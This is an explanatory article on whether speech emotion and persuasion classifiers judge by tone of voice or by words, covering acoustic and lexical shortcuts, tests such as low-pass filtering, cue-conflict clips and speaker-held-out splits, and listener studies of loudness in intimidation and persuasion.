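# Do speech models judge emotion and persuasion by tone of voice rather than by meaning?

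## What does it mean for a speech model to take an acoustic shortcut?

A speaker can say "You should think about your family" warmly, as advice to a friend who works every weekend, or coldly, as a threat. The transcript would be the same either way. The words and the delivery are separate evidence of what the speaker feels and intends, and a listener normally has both. Software that labels speech may use both, only one, or something else in the recording that has little to do with either.

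The lexical content of speech is its words, and its prosody is its pitch, loudness, rhythm and pausing. Paralinguistic information is whatever a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, age or confidence. Much of the research in this area is on speech emotion recognition, in which a system assigns an emotion category or a rating to a recording. Other systems label speech as sarcastic, intimidating, manipulative or persuasive. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes the usual approach to emotion as relying on how people say things rather than on the words themselves. Such a system can score well, but no one can tell from the score alone whether it detected anger, a loud recording or an actor whose voice was in the training data.

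### The measurable parts of a voice

*The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) set out a short standard list of vocal measurements, because research teams had been using up to several thousand and computing them in different ways. Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds, and it depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Loudness is how strong the sound seems to a listener, so GeMAPS estimates it from a spectrum modeled on human hearing. Spectral balance is how energy is divided between low and high frequencies. One measure of it compares the energy between 50 and 1,000 hertz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 hertz. A shout typically has a larger share of its energy in the upper band than a murmur does. GeMAPS estimates pausing from the length of the stretches in which the vocal folds are still, but this is approximate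 because consonants such as "s" and "f" also interrupt the vibration.

Voice quality is how clear, rough, breathy or tense a voice sounds. Jitter is the small variation in length from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the variation in their strength. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the tone with the energy of the noise around it, so a breathy voice scores low. Eyben and colleagues give a physical reason to expect such measures to reflect emotion: emotion alters bodily arousal and muscle tension, which change how a speaker produces sound and therefore the waveform.

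None of these measurements identifies a word, but GeMAPS also contains formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth, which change with the vowel as well as with the speaker's state. In an extended version of the list, Eyben and colleagues added only the coarsest measures from another spectral family, reasoning that the finer ones presumably matter more for identifying speech sounds than for describing the voice.

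### Three kinds of model

The simplest kind of speech model is a classifier trained on measured acoustic features. The extended GeMAPS list reduces a whole recording to 88 numbers, such as average pitch, the spread of loudness and the number of loudness peaks per second. A conventional algorithm then learns which combinations of these numbers go with which label. Eyben and colleagues used support-vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two classes. The 88 numbers do not preserve the order of the sounds, so nobody could recover a transcript from them. However accurately such a model flags threatening dialogues, it does not use the meaning of the words.

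Other classifiers use a speech encoder, a network that turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors. Widely used examples are wav2vec, HuBERT and WavLM. Dutta (2026), in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, explains that most pretraining of this sort hides parts of the signal and trains the network to predict them. This requires no emotion labels. To build an emotion classifier, researchers commonly take a weighted mix of the encoder's layers, average it over the recording and train a small network on the result. Dutta argues that the pretraining favours linguistic content over expressive variation. The vectors can still contain some information about both, so the classifier may use the words, the voice or a mixture, and the architecture alone doesn't show which.

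An audio language model is a large language model that takes in sound through a speech encoder and answers in text. Users can ask it what a speaker said, whether she seemed nervous, or whether the offer was a scam. Because it learned from text which words tend to go with which emotions, it can answer a question about the voice without making much use of the voice. It can also explain its answer, but the explanation doesn't necessarily name the cues that produced the answer. Dutta describes an utterance in which six annotators all heard fear. Google's Gemini 3 answered happiness, citing a "smiling" quality in the voice and a rising inflection on the word "happened". One recording can't show how often this occurs, and Dutta leaves open whether the model relied on the words or misjudged the sound.

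### When a cue is a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from research on images and text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as use in the real world. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. It learned to use position. Test pictures from the same source follow the same pattern, so nobody can tell from the test score which of the three rules the network learned.

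An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source, whereas a shortcut works on those new examples but fails when the source changes. Geirhos and colleagues reserve the term "intended solution" for a rule that works in both cases. One of their real examples is a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that the hospital's staff placed in the picture. Identifying the hospital helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

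Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply the idea to sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They built a collection in which every clip of applause also contained laughter and none of the clips of dogs, birds, cars or liquids did. A model trained on this collection can identify the applause clips by detecting laughter. Test clips of applause from the same collection also contain laughter, so they inflate the model's score and hide the problem.

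Calling a strategy a shortcut assumes that somebody knows the intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this depends on who is judging. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two things, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed relied on that definition. Researchers instead judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds in new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. These standards can conflict. Night-time brightness and the range of the tides correlate only because the moon drives both, yet a forecaster could predict the tides from the brightness reasonably well.

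Loudness and threats may be related in much the same way, with anger causing both. Whether loudness is a shortcut depends on what the label means. A raised voice is part of sounding angry, so loudness is legitimate evidence for the label "sounds angry". But it is only a correlate of the label "this dialogue contains a threat", because people also shout warnings and jokes, and they can make threats quietly.

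An acoustic shortcut is a rule that predicts a label from a property of the sound that correlates with the label in the available data but is not what the label means. The rule fails when that correlation does not hold. Suppose a collection of 100 film dialogues contains 50 threats, and the actors shout 45 of the threats and 10 of the 50 harmless dialogues. A rule that answers "threat" whenever the speech is loud gets 85 of the 100 right without using the words. It gets the 5 quiet threats and the 10 shouted harmless dialogues wrong.

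The loudness rule has mixed results by Bell and Wang's standards. Loudness is irrelevant to the meaning of the words. But the rule might still hold in other films if directors share the same habits, and a person might well flinch at a shout before taking in the sentence. The rule would harm people who speak loudly for other reasons, such as poor hearing.

### Four ways to arrive at an answer

A model's answer can rest on legitimate use of the voice, an acoustic shortcut, a lexical shortcut or a dataset artefact. A model takes a lexical shortcut when it answers a question about the voice from the words alone. A dataset artefact is a pattern that comes from how people recorded, labelled or split the data, and that lets a model score well without doing the task.

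| Basis of the answer | Label | Cue in use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid use of the voice | Sounds angry | Loud, tense voice | An actor shouts "The cloth is lying on the fridge"; the model answers "angry" |
| Acoustic shortcut | Contains a threat | Loudness | A father shouts "Dinner's getting cold!"; the model answers "threat" |
| Lexical shortcut | Sounds happy | The words | A woman says "What wonderful news" in a flat, bitter voice; the model answers "happy" |
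| Dataset artefact | Sounds sad | Hiss from one microphone | The team recorded all its sad clips in one room; the model answers "sad" to any clip from there |

The title of *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) raises the suspicion that audio models take a lexical shortcut, relying on the words and ignoring the voice. This is a shortcut only when the label concerns the voice. If the task is to decide whether a dialogue contains an explicit threat, a model is right to work from the words.

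Artefacts overlap with acoustic shortcuts, since microphone hiss is also a property of the sound, but they need a separate name because the remedy is different. New recordings or a better split of the data will expose a model's reliance on hiss, but shouting and threatening are linked outside any dataset, so that link will appear in new data too. Artefacts can also involve the speakers. In several standard collections the same actors record every emotion, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a random split then puts the same voices into training and test data.

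A cue can be real evidence for a label and still be a poor rule for assigning it. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Elephants do have that texture, but the classifiers treat it as the whole definition. A speech model that equates anger with loudness makes a similar mistake when it labels a cheering crowd as angry. Some labels depend on both words and delivery. Sarcasm often lies in the mismatch between friendly words and an unfriendly delivery, and persuasiveness is an effect on listeners to which a strong argument and a confident voice may both contribute. For labels like these, the mistake is ignoring either words or delivery where it matters, and using either one is not in itself a shortcut.

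### Who assigns the label

The people who label a dataset decide, often without intending to, whether the words or the tone of voice can give the correct answer. In some datasets, the label is the emotion an actor was told to express. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, had 24 professional actors speak matched statements in set emotions such as calm, anger and fear, and 247 untrained people then rated the recordings. For the Berlin database EMO-DB, ten actors spoke ten short German sentences, including the one about the cloth on the fridge, in seven emotional states. Most studies use only the 494 recordings that listeners found sufficiently natural and identifiable. Since the actors use the same sentences for every emotion, the words carry almost no information about the label, and a model has to use the sound. The drawback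 is that the label records what an actor was trying to portray, and Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, warn that such performances are often exaggerated or stereotyped.

In their own corpus, at least five listeners label each clip of spontaneous podcast speech by choosing its main emotion and rating it from 1 to 7 on three scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from submissive to in control. The label on each scale is the average rating. A furious shout and a delighted one both score high on arousal but are at opposite ends of the valence scale. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and often excited, but they tend to differ in dominance.

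These listeners heard the words along with the voice. A low valence rating may come from a sad story or from a sad tone, and the label does not record which. If the label means "what listeners perceived in this clip", a model that predicts the ratings partly from the words is not taking a shortcut. But presenting the same model as a judge of tone would be misleading. The choice of clips could also introduce an artefact. Busso and colleagues searched millions of mostly neutral segments with existing emotion models, some of which used sound and some transcripts. They used many different models so that no single one would shape the corpus.

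Emotion ratings can change when raters see the speaker as well as hear the voice. *Stimulus Modality Matters* (Chou, Wu and Lee, 2024) points out that the raters of IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations, watched video with sound. Most models trained on its labels receive only the audio. Another collection, CREMA-D, has separate ratings from the voice alone, the face alone and the two together. For one clip described in the paper, four of the eight voice-only ratings were neutral, two were anger and two were sadness. When raters could also see the face, six ratings were anger, two were sadness and none were neutral. A model that labels the audio of this clip "neutral" would match the most common voice-only rating but none of the ratings from people who also saw the actor.

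Readers can assign labels too. In *MentalManip* (2024), for instance, annotators judged written film dialogues for manipulation, so whether a label is correct depends only on the words, and the voice can at most correlate with it. *EmoMM* (2026) had annotators judge the words, the voice and the silent picture of the same video clips in separate passes. For the voice, they were instructed to attend to intonation and speaking style and not to use the transcript as the main cue. This reduces the influence of the words on the voice labels but doesn't eliminate it, because fluent listeners can't help understanding what is said.

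Speakers can also rate their own emotions, and their ratings may not match other people's. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compares speakers' and observers' ratings of a collection of unscripted monologues, and finds moderate agreement on valence and none on arousal. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes and observers rated segments of about twelve seconds. Even so, a model that perfectly reproduced other people's ratings could be wrong about what the speaker felt.

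## What tests can separate a shortcut from understanding?

A classifier that gives higher anger scores to louder clips may not be using loudness. Angry speakers also tend to raise their pitch, tense their voices and choose angry words, so a classifier that used only the words could produce the same pattern. To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue, or its link with the label, and see whether the answers change. They can remove the words or the voice, combine words and a voice that conflict, edit the voice, or split the data differently. Examining a model's internal vectors involves no such change, so on its own it provides weaker evidence.

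### Removing the words or the voice

The simplest way to remove the voice is to give a text model only the transcript. If it labels as many clips correctly as an audio model does, the words are enough to reach that score on that dataset. But the audio model may have reached the same score by using the voice, because the words and the voice suggest the same label in most recordings.

Removing the words is harder. The usual tool is a low-pass filter, which cuts out sound above a chosen frequency. *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering* (Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter, 2025) uses a limit of 300 hertz, because vowels lie mostly between 250 and 2,000 hertz and consonants reach 8,000. Much of the melody and rhythm of the speech survives. The model had to find the part of a spoken passage that answers a spoken question, and was scored from 0 to 100 on overlap with the correct part. It scored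 36 with natural speech, 18 with filtered speech and at best 6 with white noise, so prosody was of some use even for this task.

A model trained on filtered speech scored 18 on a test of filtered speech, while a model trained on natural speech scored 11. A drop in accuracy after filtering may therefore mean only that the sound is unfamiliar to the model. This is a particular problem with commercial audio language models that outsiders can't retrain.

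Filtering also doesn't remove all the words. According to Lolli and colleagues (2015), in *Sound frequency affects speech emotion perception*, a filter near 500 hertz makes speech unintelligible to human listeners but keeps most prosodic cues. Machines can recover more of the words. Porteš and Horák (2026), in *Prosody-to-Text*, trained the speech recogniser Whisper on speech filtered at about 450 hertz. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, was 37%, and it transcribed one utterance in ten perfectly. On recordings from a television series made after Whisper's release, the rate was 60%. Some of the transcription was informed guesswork, since a version of the model given only the pitch and energy of the speech still reached 31% of a perfect score on the first dataset.

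Before this extra training, even a larger version of Whisper had an error rate of about 100%. A recogniser can therefore fail on words that another model could extract, which weakens a common check on the filter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this check in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, a study of sarcasm. They ran a speech recogniser on their 300-hertz audio, found character error rates above 90%, and concluded that the words were largely unrecoverable. Chi and colleagues have better evidence, because they varied the filter's frequency limit. As they raised it from 200 to 400 hertz, the error rate of a recogniser trained on filtered speech fell from 80% to 49%, yet their question-answering model did about equally well throughout. If that model had depended on leftover words, it should have improved as more of them came through.

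Playing a recording backwards is an easier test. In *Back in time*, Scharinger (2026) reviewed 158 studies of reversed speech and found that 127 used it as a control condition. Reversal keeps the overall spectrum, average pitch, jitter and shimmer, but makes most sentences unintelligible. A classifier that relies on these measures should give nearly the same answers whether the recording is played forwards or backwards. But reversal also turns rising pitch into falling pitch and distorts how loudness changes within syllables, so a model that loses accuracy may have been using either the words or these patterns of pitch and loudness. Vowels also stay recognisable, and very short clips may remain partly intelligible.

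Neutral resynthesis keeps the words but replaces the speaker's voice with an unemotional synthetic one. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) transcribed podcast clips automatically and had a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts. They ran an emotion classifier, built on the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0, on both versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with listeners' ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.39 for valence and from 0.75 to 0.04 for arousal. The classifier evidently got much of its valence information, but almost none of its arousal information, from the words. If anything, the test understates the role of the words, since the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%. The synthetic voice also isn't perfectly flat, because its pitch still follows the structure of the sentence.

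### Setting the words against the voice

In a cue-conflict test, the words in each clip point to one label and the voice to another, and researchers score the model's answers against both labels.

A test could use 25 invented sentences. Ten have words that suggest anger, and five each have words that suggest happiness, sadness and no emotion. An actor speaks every sentence in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral tone, which makes 100 clips, and the model has to name the tone of each clip. A model that follows only the words gives the same answer for all four versions of a sentence. That answer matches the tone of exactly one version, so the model scores 25%.

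The model's answers agree with the word label on all 100 clips, so they are systematic. But its score is 25%, which is also what blind guessing would get with four emotions. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the model was answering at random.

A chance baseline helps in interpreting such scores. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* uses one that allows for a model's favourite answers. Let pᵢ be the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ the share of clips whose true label is i. If someone shuffled the answers among the clips, the expected accuracy would be:

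chance = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

The model that follows the words answers "angry" 40% of the time and each of the other three answers 20% of the time. Each vocal label applies to 25% of the clips. Chance agreement with the vocal labels is therefore 0.40 × 0.25 + 3 × (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.25, exactly the model's score, so this baseline alone doesn't reveal the strategy either. The labels based on the words are split 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so chance agreement with them is 0.40² + 3 × 0.20² = 0.28, far below the model's 100%.

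| Invented model | Accuracy against vocal label | Agreement with word label | Chance of agreeing with word label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the words | 25% | 100% | 28% |
| Follows only the voice | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Guesses at random | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Always answers "angry" | 25% | 40% | 40% |

The last row shows why the baseline has to use the model's own answers. The model reaches 40% agreement, above the one in four expected from random guessing, only by repeating the most common word label. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* gives a real example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on a set of emotionless transcripts, and its chance baseline was also 96.6%, because the right answer was always "neutral".

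Scoring the matching and conflicting clips separately also exposes a model that follows the words. It gets all 25 matching clips right and all 75 conflicting clips wrong, whereas a model that guesses would get about a quarter of each right. On a dataset of only matching clips, the model that follows the words would score 100%.

Real models can come very close to this invented one. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested the audio language model Audio Flamingo 3 on a set of synthetic clips whose sentences named an emotion. The model scored 25.0% when graded against the emotion in the voice and 100% when graded against the emotion in the words.

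When the label concerns the words, the voice becomes the possible shortcut. To test a threat detector, researchers would have an actor speak threatening sentences warmly and harmless ones sternly. The correct labels would depend on the words, so answers that followed the tone instead would reveal an acoustic shortcut.

Cue conflict tests show whether a model follows the words or the voice when the two disagree. They don't show that it ignores the other cue the rest of the time, and a model that follows angry words may still use the voice when the words are neutral. The tests also depend on the voice sounding as intended. When Corrêa and colleagues asked people to name the tone of their synthetic clips, the answers matched the intended emotion 39% of the time for the synthesiser used for the Audio Flamingo result, compared with 71% for real recordings. It isn't reasonable to expect a model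 to score near 100% against vocal labels like these, but how often it agrees with the words is still informative.

*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) describes how to make clips whose tone conflicts with their words by copying the tone of acted recordings onto new sentences. Actors often exaggerate, so these clips test an easy version of the task, and a model that passes may still miss ordinary irritation or worry.

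### Editing one property of the voice

Researchers can also keep a recording's words and change only its pitch, loudness or timing. They then measure the flip rate, which is the share of edited clips whose predicted label changes. Chen and colleagues raised the pitch and lengthened the pauses of sincere clips that models had labelled correctly, and in one condition about 60% flipped to "sarcastic". The opposite edit corrected between 30% and 56% of the models' earlier false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but because pitch and pauses were changed together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

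Editing software takes speech apart and rebuilds it, which can leave audible traces. In Chen and colleagues' study, a speech recogniser could still transcribe the edited clips almost as well as the originals, but an automated rating of sound quality fell. A model might respond to that loss of quality. Researchers can control for this by also running each clip through the same software with the pitch and pauses unchanged, then counting how often the model's answer flips. If 30 of 100 clips flip after a pitch edit and 12 flip after rebuilding alone, the pitch change accounts for only about 18 percentage points.

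Researchers can also edit speech by flattening one property of the voice, such as pitch or loudness. *Yeah, Un, Oh* (2024) tested a model that predicts when a listener will make a brief response such as "yeah". Flattening the loudness of the speaker's voice hurt the predictions more than flattening the pitch, which suggests that the model relied more on loudness. But Chi and colleagues, who also flattened speech, warn that evening out the loudness amplifies breaths and the noise in short silences. Those sounds could have caused some of the extra errors.

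Even a clean edit may not correspond to anything speakers do. Turning up the volume of a murmur produces a loud murmur rather than a shout, which also has a different spectral balance and a tenser voice. A model that doesn't react to the change in volume may still react to shouting.

Speech synthesis offers more natural variation but somewhat less control. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) had a synthesiser speak 24 sentences in all eight combinations of fast or slow, loud or soft, and lively or flat pitch. Asking for a slow voice might also produce a quieter one, so they generated 100 candidates for each sentence and condition and selected those that differed strongly in the intended property and little in the other two. In the final set, the intended differences ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 standard deviations, and the unintended ones stayed below 0.25.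 They also found no systematic differences in two measures of voice quality, but they concede that they can't guarantee that they completely isolated each property, since a synthesiser may change something nobody measured.

With a proper control, a change in the model's answer shows that the edited property influenced it. To judge whether that influence was a mistake, researchers also need to know how listeners hear the edited clip.

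### Splitting the data differently

All the edits above take place after training. Researchers can also leave the recordings alone and change which of them the model sees in training. In speaker-independent evaluation, every speaker in the test set is absent from the training set. The measure is the accuracy lost:

accuracy lost = accuracy with a random split − accuracy with speakers held out

If a classifier scores 90% on speakers who also appear in its training data and 70% on speakers who don't, it probably relies on familiar voices. But the held-out speakers might also be harder to classify. In a collection of only ten actors, one who speaks unclearly can change the result considerably. Researchers can reduce this problem by holding out each speaker in turn and keeping the amount of training data the same in both conditions. They can do the same with sentences, rooms and microphones.

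An experimenter can also break the link between a class and a feature that usually accompanies it. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn a new class of sound from a few examples. Each class has a particular background in those examples, but the backgrounds change in the test. Leading methods perform much worse after this change, even those built on large pretrained audio models, so a more powerful encoder does not in itself protect against shortcuts.

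A large drop in performance on a new split shows that the model depended on something the split removed. It doesn't show what that was, because holding out a speaker also removes an accent, a pitch range and often a particular microphone. A small drop is reassuring only about the factor held out. If the film actors in a collection all shout their threats, a detector that relies on shouting will easily pass a test on new speakers.

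### Probing a model's internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. They run recordings through the model, save the vectors from one layer, and train the probe to predict, for example, the speaker's gender from them. Then they test the probe on recordings it hasn't seen. If it does much better than always giving the most common answer, the vectors contain information about the speaker's gender, though the model may never use it.

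In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen to a sentence and rate a translation of it. In French, Spanish and Italian, the correct word endings can depend on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Probes accurately recovered the speaker's gender from the vectors of a rating model built on Whisper. Yet when two translations differed only in these endings, the model rated the correct one higher just 51% to 53% of the time.

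They also replaced each recording with a randomly chosen one to test whether the models used the speech. The Whisper-based model's agreement with human ratings fell by only 2.4 points, from an already low 17.8. Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, lost 28 of its 32 points, so it was clearly using the speech. Its vectors also contained the speaker's gender, but it too did not use that information in its ratings. A model can therefore rely on a recording and still ignore some of the information in it.

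A model can also hold information about words without using it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built a second version of their emotion classifier by leaving the pretrained encoder unchanged and training only a final layer. The encoder must have held information about the words, because it adapts to speech recognition with very little training. But on the neutral resynthesis, this version's agreement with listeners on valence was 0.015, practically zero.

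An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a small classifier can't extract. To show that a model uses what a probe has found, researchers need to alter that information, in the sound or in the vectors, and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these tests start from a suspected shortcut, such as reliance on pitch. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, whose classifier learned to detect applause by the laughter that accompanies it, have a method for finding possible shortcuts when researchers don't already suspect one. The method doesn't require access to the classifier's internals.

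The method divides each clip into segments of a tenth of a second, replaces some of them with silence or noise, and records how the classifier's output changes. After many trials, a simple statistical model estimates how much each segment contributed. The pipeline keeps the most important tenth of the clip, silences the rest, and has six audio language models describe what remains. A text model then reads the descriptions of 30 clips from one class and groups them into five recurring concepts that set this class apart from the others. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it. Finally, a person reviews the list and decides, for example, whether "laughter" is a sensible basis for detecting applause.

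To test whether this works, Bolaños and colleagues planted five shortcuts by choosing training clips in which a target sound occurred with a second sound. They trained a separate classifier for each pair and tested it on target clips with and without the second sound. They kept the test clips for the other classes the same. Each score below is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

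| Target sound | Planted sound | Score with planted sound | Score without it | Telling concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | Continuous sound |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the planted sound, so they had learned the shortcut. The pipeline clearly identified the planted sound in three cases. For the birds, it found only "continuous sound", which would still give an auditor a reason to listen to the clips.

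In the dog classifier's training data, every dog clip contained a ticking clock and no other clip did. Yet the classifier did equally well with and without the clock, and the pipeline identified barking, not ticking, as its cue. An auditor who inspected only the dataset would have seen the perfect correlation and wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the clock.

In applause clips without laughter, the pipeline also mistakenly found "explosion", apparently a misdescription of dense clapping, and "beep", probably from music cut off abruptly. These errors matter more for speech, because the method would depend on audio language models to describe a tone of voice, and their ability to do that is in doubt. A more basic obstacle is that silencing a stern tone also removes the words spoken in it. Laughter and applause, by contrast, can occur at different moments, so silencing one may leave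 the other intact.

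## What do loudness, sternness and warmth tell human listeners?

A model that gives a high threat score to anyone who speaks loudly and sternly may be copying human listeners, who also hear force in such a voice. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what, and how much, people can learn from these cues.

A speaker can sound intimidating, intend to intimidate, or succeed in making someone back down, and often does one without the others. A man with a booming voice may alarm strangers when he orders coffee, though he means no harm. A nervous teenager may try to scare off a bully and only make him laugh. Similarly, a speaker can sound persuasive or try to persuade without changing anyone's mind.

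### Loudness in an imagined fight

Large animals generally make lower sounds than small ones, so biologists have long expected a low voice to make an animal seem big and dangerous. Anikin, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Loudness in Vocal Intimidation*, tested whether loudness matters too. They recorded 72 adults in France and Sweden with no professional singing or drama training. One group tried to sound small and then large, another weak and then strong, and a third submissive and then aggressive. Later, everyone imagined being in a fight and yelled as loudly as possible without using words.

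The table shows the average change from each speaker's ordinary voice. A rise of 6 decibels doubles the pressure of the sound wave, and twelve semitones make an octave.

| Speaker's aim | Change in loudness | Change in pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Sound small | −0.5 decibels | +16.0 semitones |
| Sound large | +11.7 decibels | +2.6 semitones |
| Sound weak | −5.8 decibels | +3.4 semitones |
| Sound strong | +13.7 decibels | +7.2 semitones |
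| Sound submissive | −1.1 decibels | +5.2 semitones |
| Sound aggressive | +15.5 decibels | +7.0 semitones |
| Win an imagined fight | about +25 to +30 decibels | +15.0 semitones |

People spoke much louder when trying to sound large, strong or aggressive, even before anyone told them to be loud. They used pitch as the biologists would expect only when conveying size, with "small" voices more than an octave above "large" ones, but they raised their pitch to sound strong or aggressive.

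The likely reason is that it is physically hard to sound very loud and very low at once. To get louder, a speaker pushes air through the vocal folds at higher pressure, which also makes them vibrate faster. Opening the mouth wide lets more sound out but raises the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. When Anikin and colleagues asked speakers simply to go from quiet to loud, pitch rose by almost two semitones for every 6 decibels. Speakers in the imagined fight partly made up for this with harshness, an irregular vibration of the vocal folds that makes a voice sound rougher and lower.

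The team then ran four experiments with 498 listeners. On a 100-point scale, listeners rated the free yells from the imagined fight 46 points higher for strength and 51 points higher for aggression than the attempts to sound small, weak or submissive. Among the fight recordings, an extra 6 decibels made a speaker seem 10 or 11 points more intimidating and 8 points larger.

The evidence that low pitch conveys size comes more from what the speakers did than from how listeners rated the fight recordings. At the original volume, higher-pitched yells sounded, if anything, slightly larger. When the researchers set every recording to the same peak level, this link disappeared for female speakers and reversed for male speakers, but an octave still changed perceived size by only 5 points. Adjusting the volume of recordings can therefore change what pitch appears to mean, for a model as well as for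 a person. The researchers suspect that listeners can still partly work out how loud a yell originally was after the adjustment.

Loudness also partly indicated how strong the speakers were. Among speakers of the same sex, Anikin and colleagues found that a yell one standard deviation louder, at the same pitch, went with a grip about 0.4 standard deviations stronger. Lower pitch at the same loudness predicted grip strength about equally well. A voice that is both low and loud may be hard for a weak person to fake, though the researchers haven't tested that.

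This is good evidence about attempts to intimidate and the impressions they make, but not about whether they succeed, because there was no real opponent who could back down. The sounds listeners rated also contained no words, so the study can't show how people weigh a loud voice against a harmless sentence. All the participants were adults living in Europe, and the researchers warn that loudness may work differently where dominance is social rather than physical, as in a political debate.

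### Persuading with the same words

Loudness can also help speakers who don't want to frighten anyone. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had people read the same text aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener. The speakers could use their voices however they liked but couldn't change the words. Each listener heard one recording. In the first three experiments, listeners rated a television or a task on a seven-point scale. In the fourth, they chose between the task the speaker recommended and another.

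| Text | Speakers | Listeners | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television review | 24 | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | d = 0.15 |
| Television review, with or without an open statement of intent to persuade | 49 | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | d = 0.18 |
| Speaker's own review of a task | 45 | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | d = 0.28 |
| Speaker's own review of a task | 2 | 1,313 | 76% chose it | 81% chose it | odds ratio 1.40 |

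The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, values of 0.15 to 0.28 mean that a randomly chosen listener who heard the persuasive reading would give a higher rating than one who heard the normal reading about 54% to 58% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The fourth experiment shows how little such an effect helps predict a single person's choice. Most listeners chose the recommended task after either reading, so the best guess is that a listener will choose it, whichever reading they heard. Van Zant and Berger selected the two speakers because their volume changed by a typical amount between readings while their other vocal cues changed little, and they acknowledge that these speakers may have been unusually persuasive.

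The effect was about as large even when a notice told listeners that the manufacturer had paid for the review, or when the speaker said he or she wanted to convince them. In the third experiment, a persuasive voice made the attempt to persuade somewhat more obvious to listeners, but they still liked the task more. By contrast, asking speakers to write more persuasive words had no detectable effect on opinions.

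Van Zant and Berger think the persuasive readings worked because they made speakers sound more confident. In the fourth experiment, speakers who sounded confident seemed to like the task more, and listeners who got that impression were more likely to choose it. This explanation fits the data, but they measured perceived confidence rather than varying it separately, so some listeners may have rated a speaker as confident because they already agreed with the recommendation.

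In the persuasive readings from the first three experiments, people spoke louder, higher and faster, and varied their volume more. Of these changes, only volume and its variation predicted listeners' opinions. In a new sample of 44 speakers with clip-on microphones, which stay at a fixed distance from the mouth, volume increased by an average of just 1 decibel.

Volume explains only a small part of the effect. Controlling for both volume measures reduced the standardised effect of the persuasive reading on opinions from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of what moved listeners must have been something else in the voice. A model that judged persuasiveness by loudness would be using a real cue but would miss nearly all of the effect.

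### Confidence and careful listening

According to Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, confident speakers tend to speak louder and faster, with lower pitch and falling intonation at the end of a sentence. The finding about pitch seems to conflict with Van Zant and Berger's, whose speakers raised their pitch and sounded more confident when they tried to persuade. The physical link between loudness and pitch may explain this. Software can lower a voice's pitch without making it quieter, but people who speak louder usually raise their pitch too. Anikin and colleagues give the same explanation for similar contradictions in research on dominance.

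Guyer and colleagues argue that a confident voice can influence both people who think hard about an argument and people who aren't paying attention to it, though in different ways. They use the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory in which the effect of a cue depends on how carefully someone considers a message.

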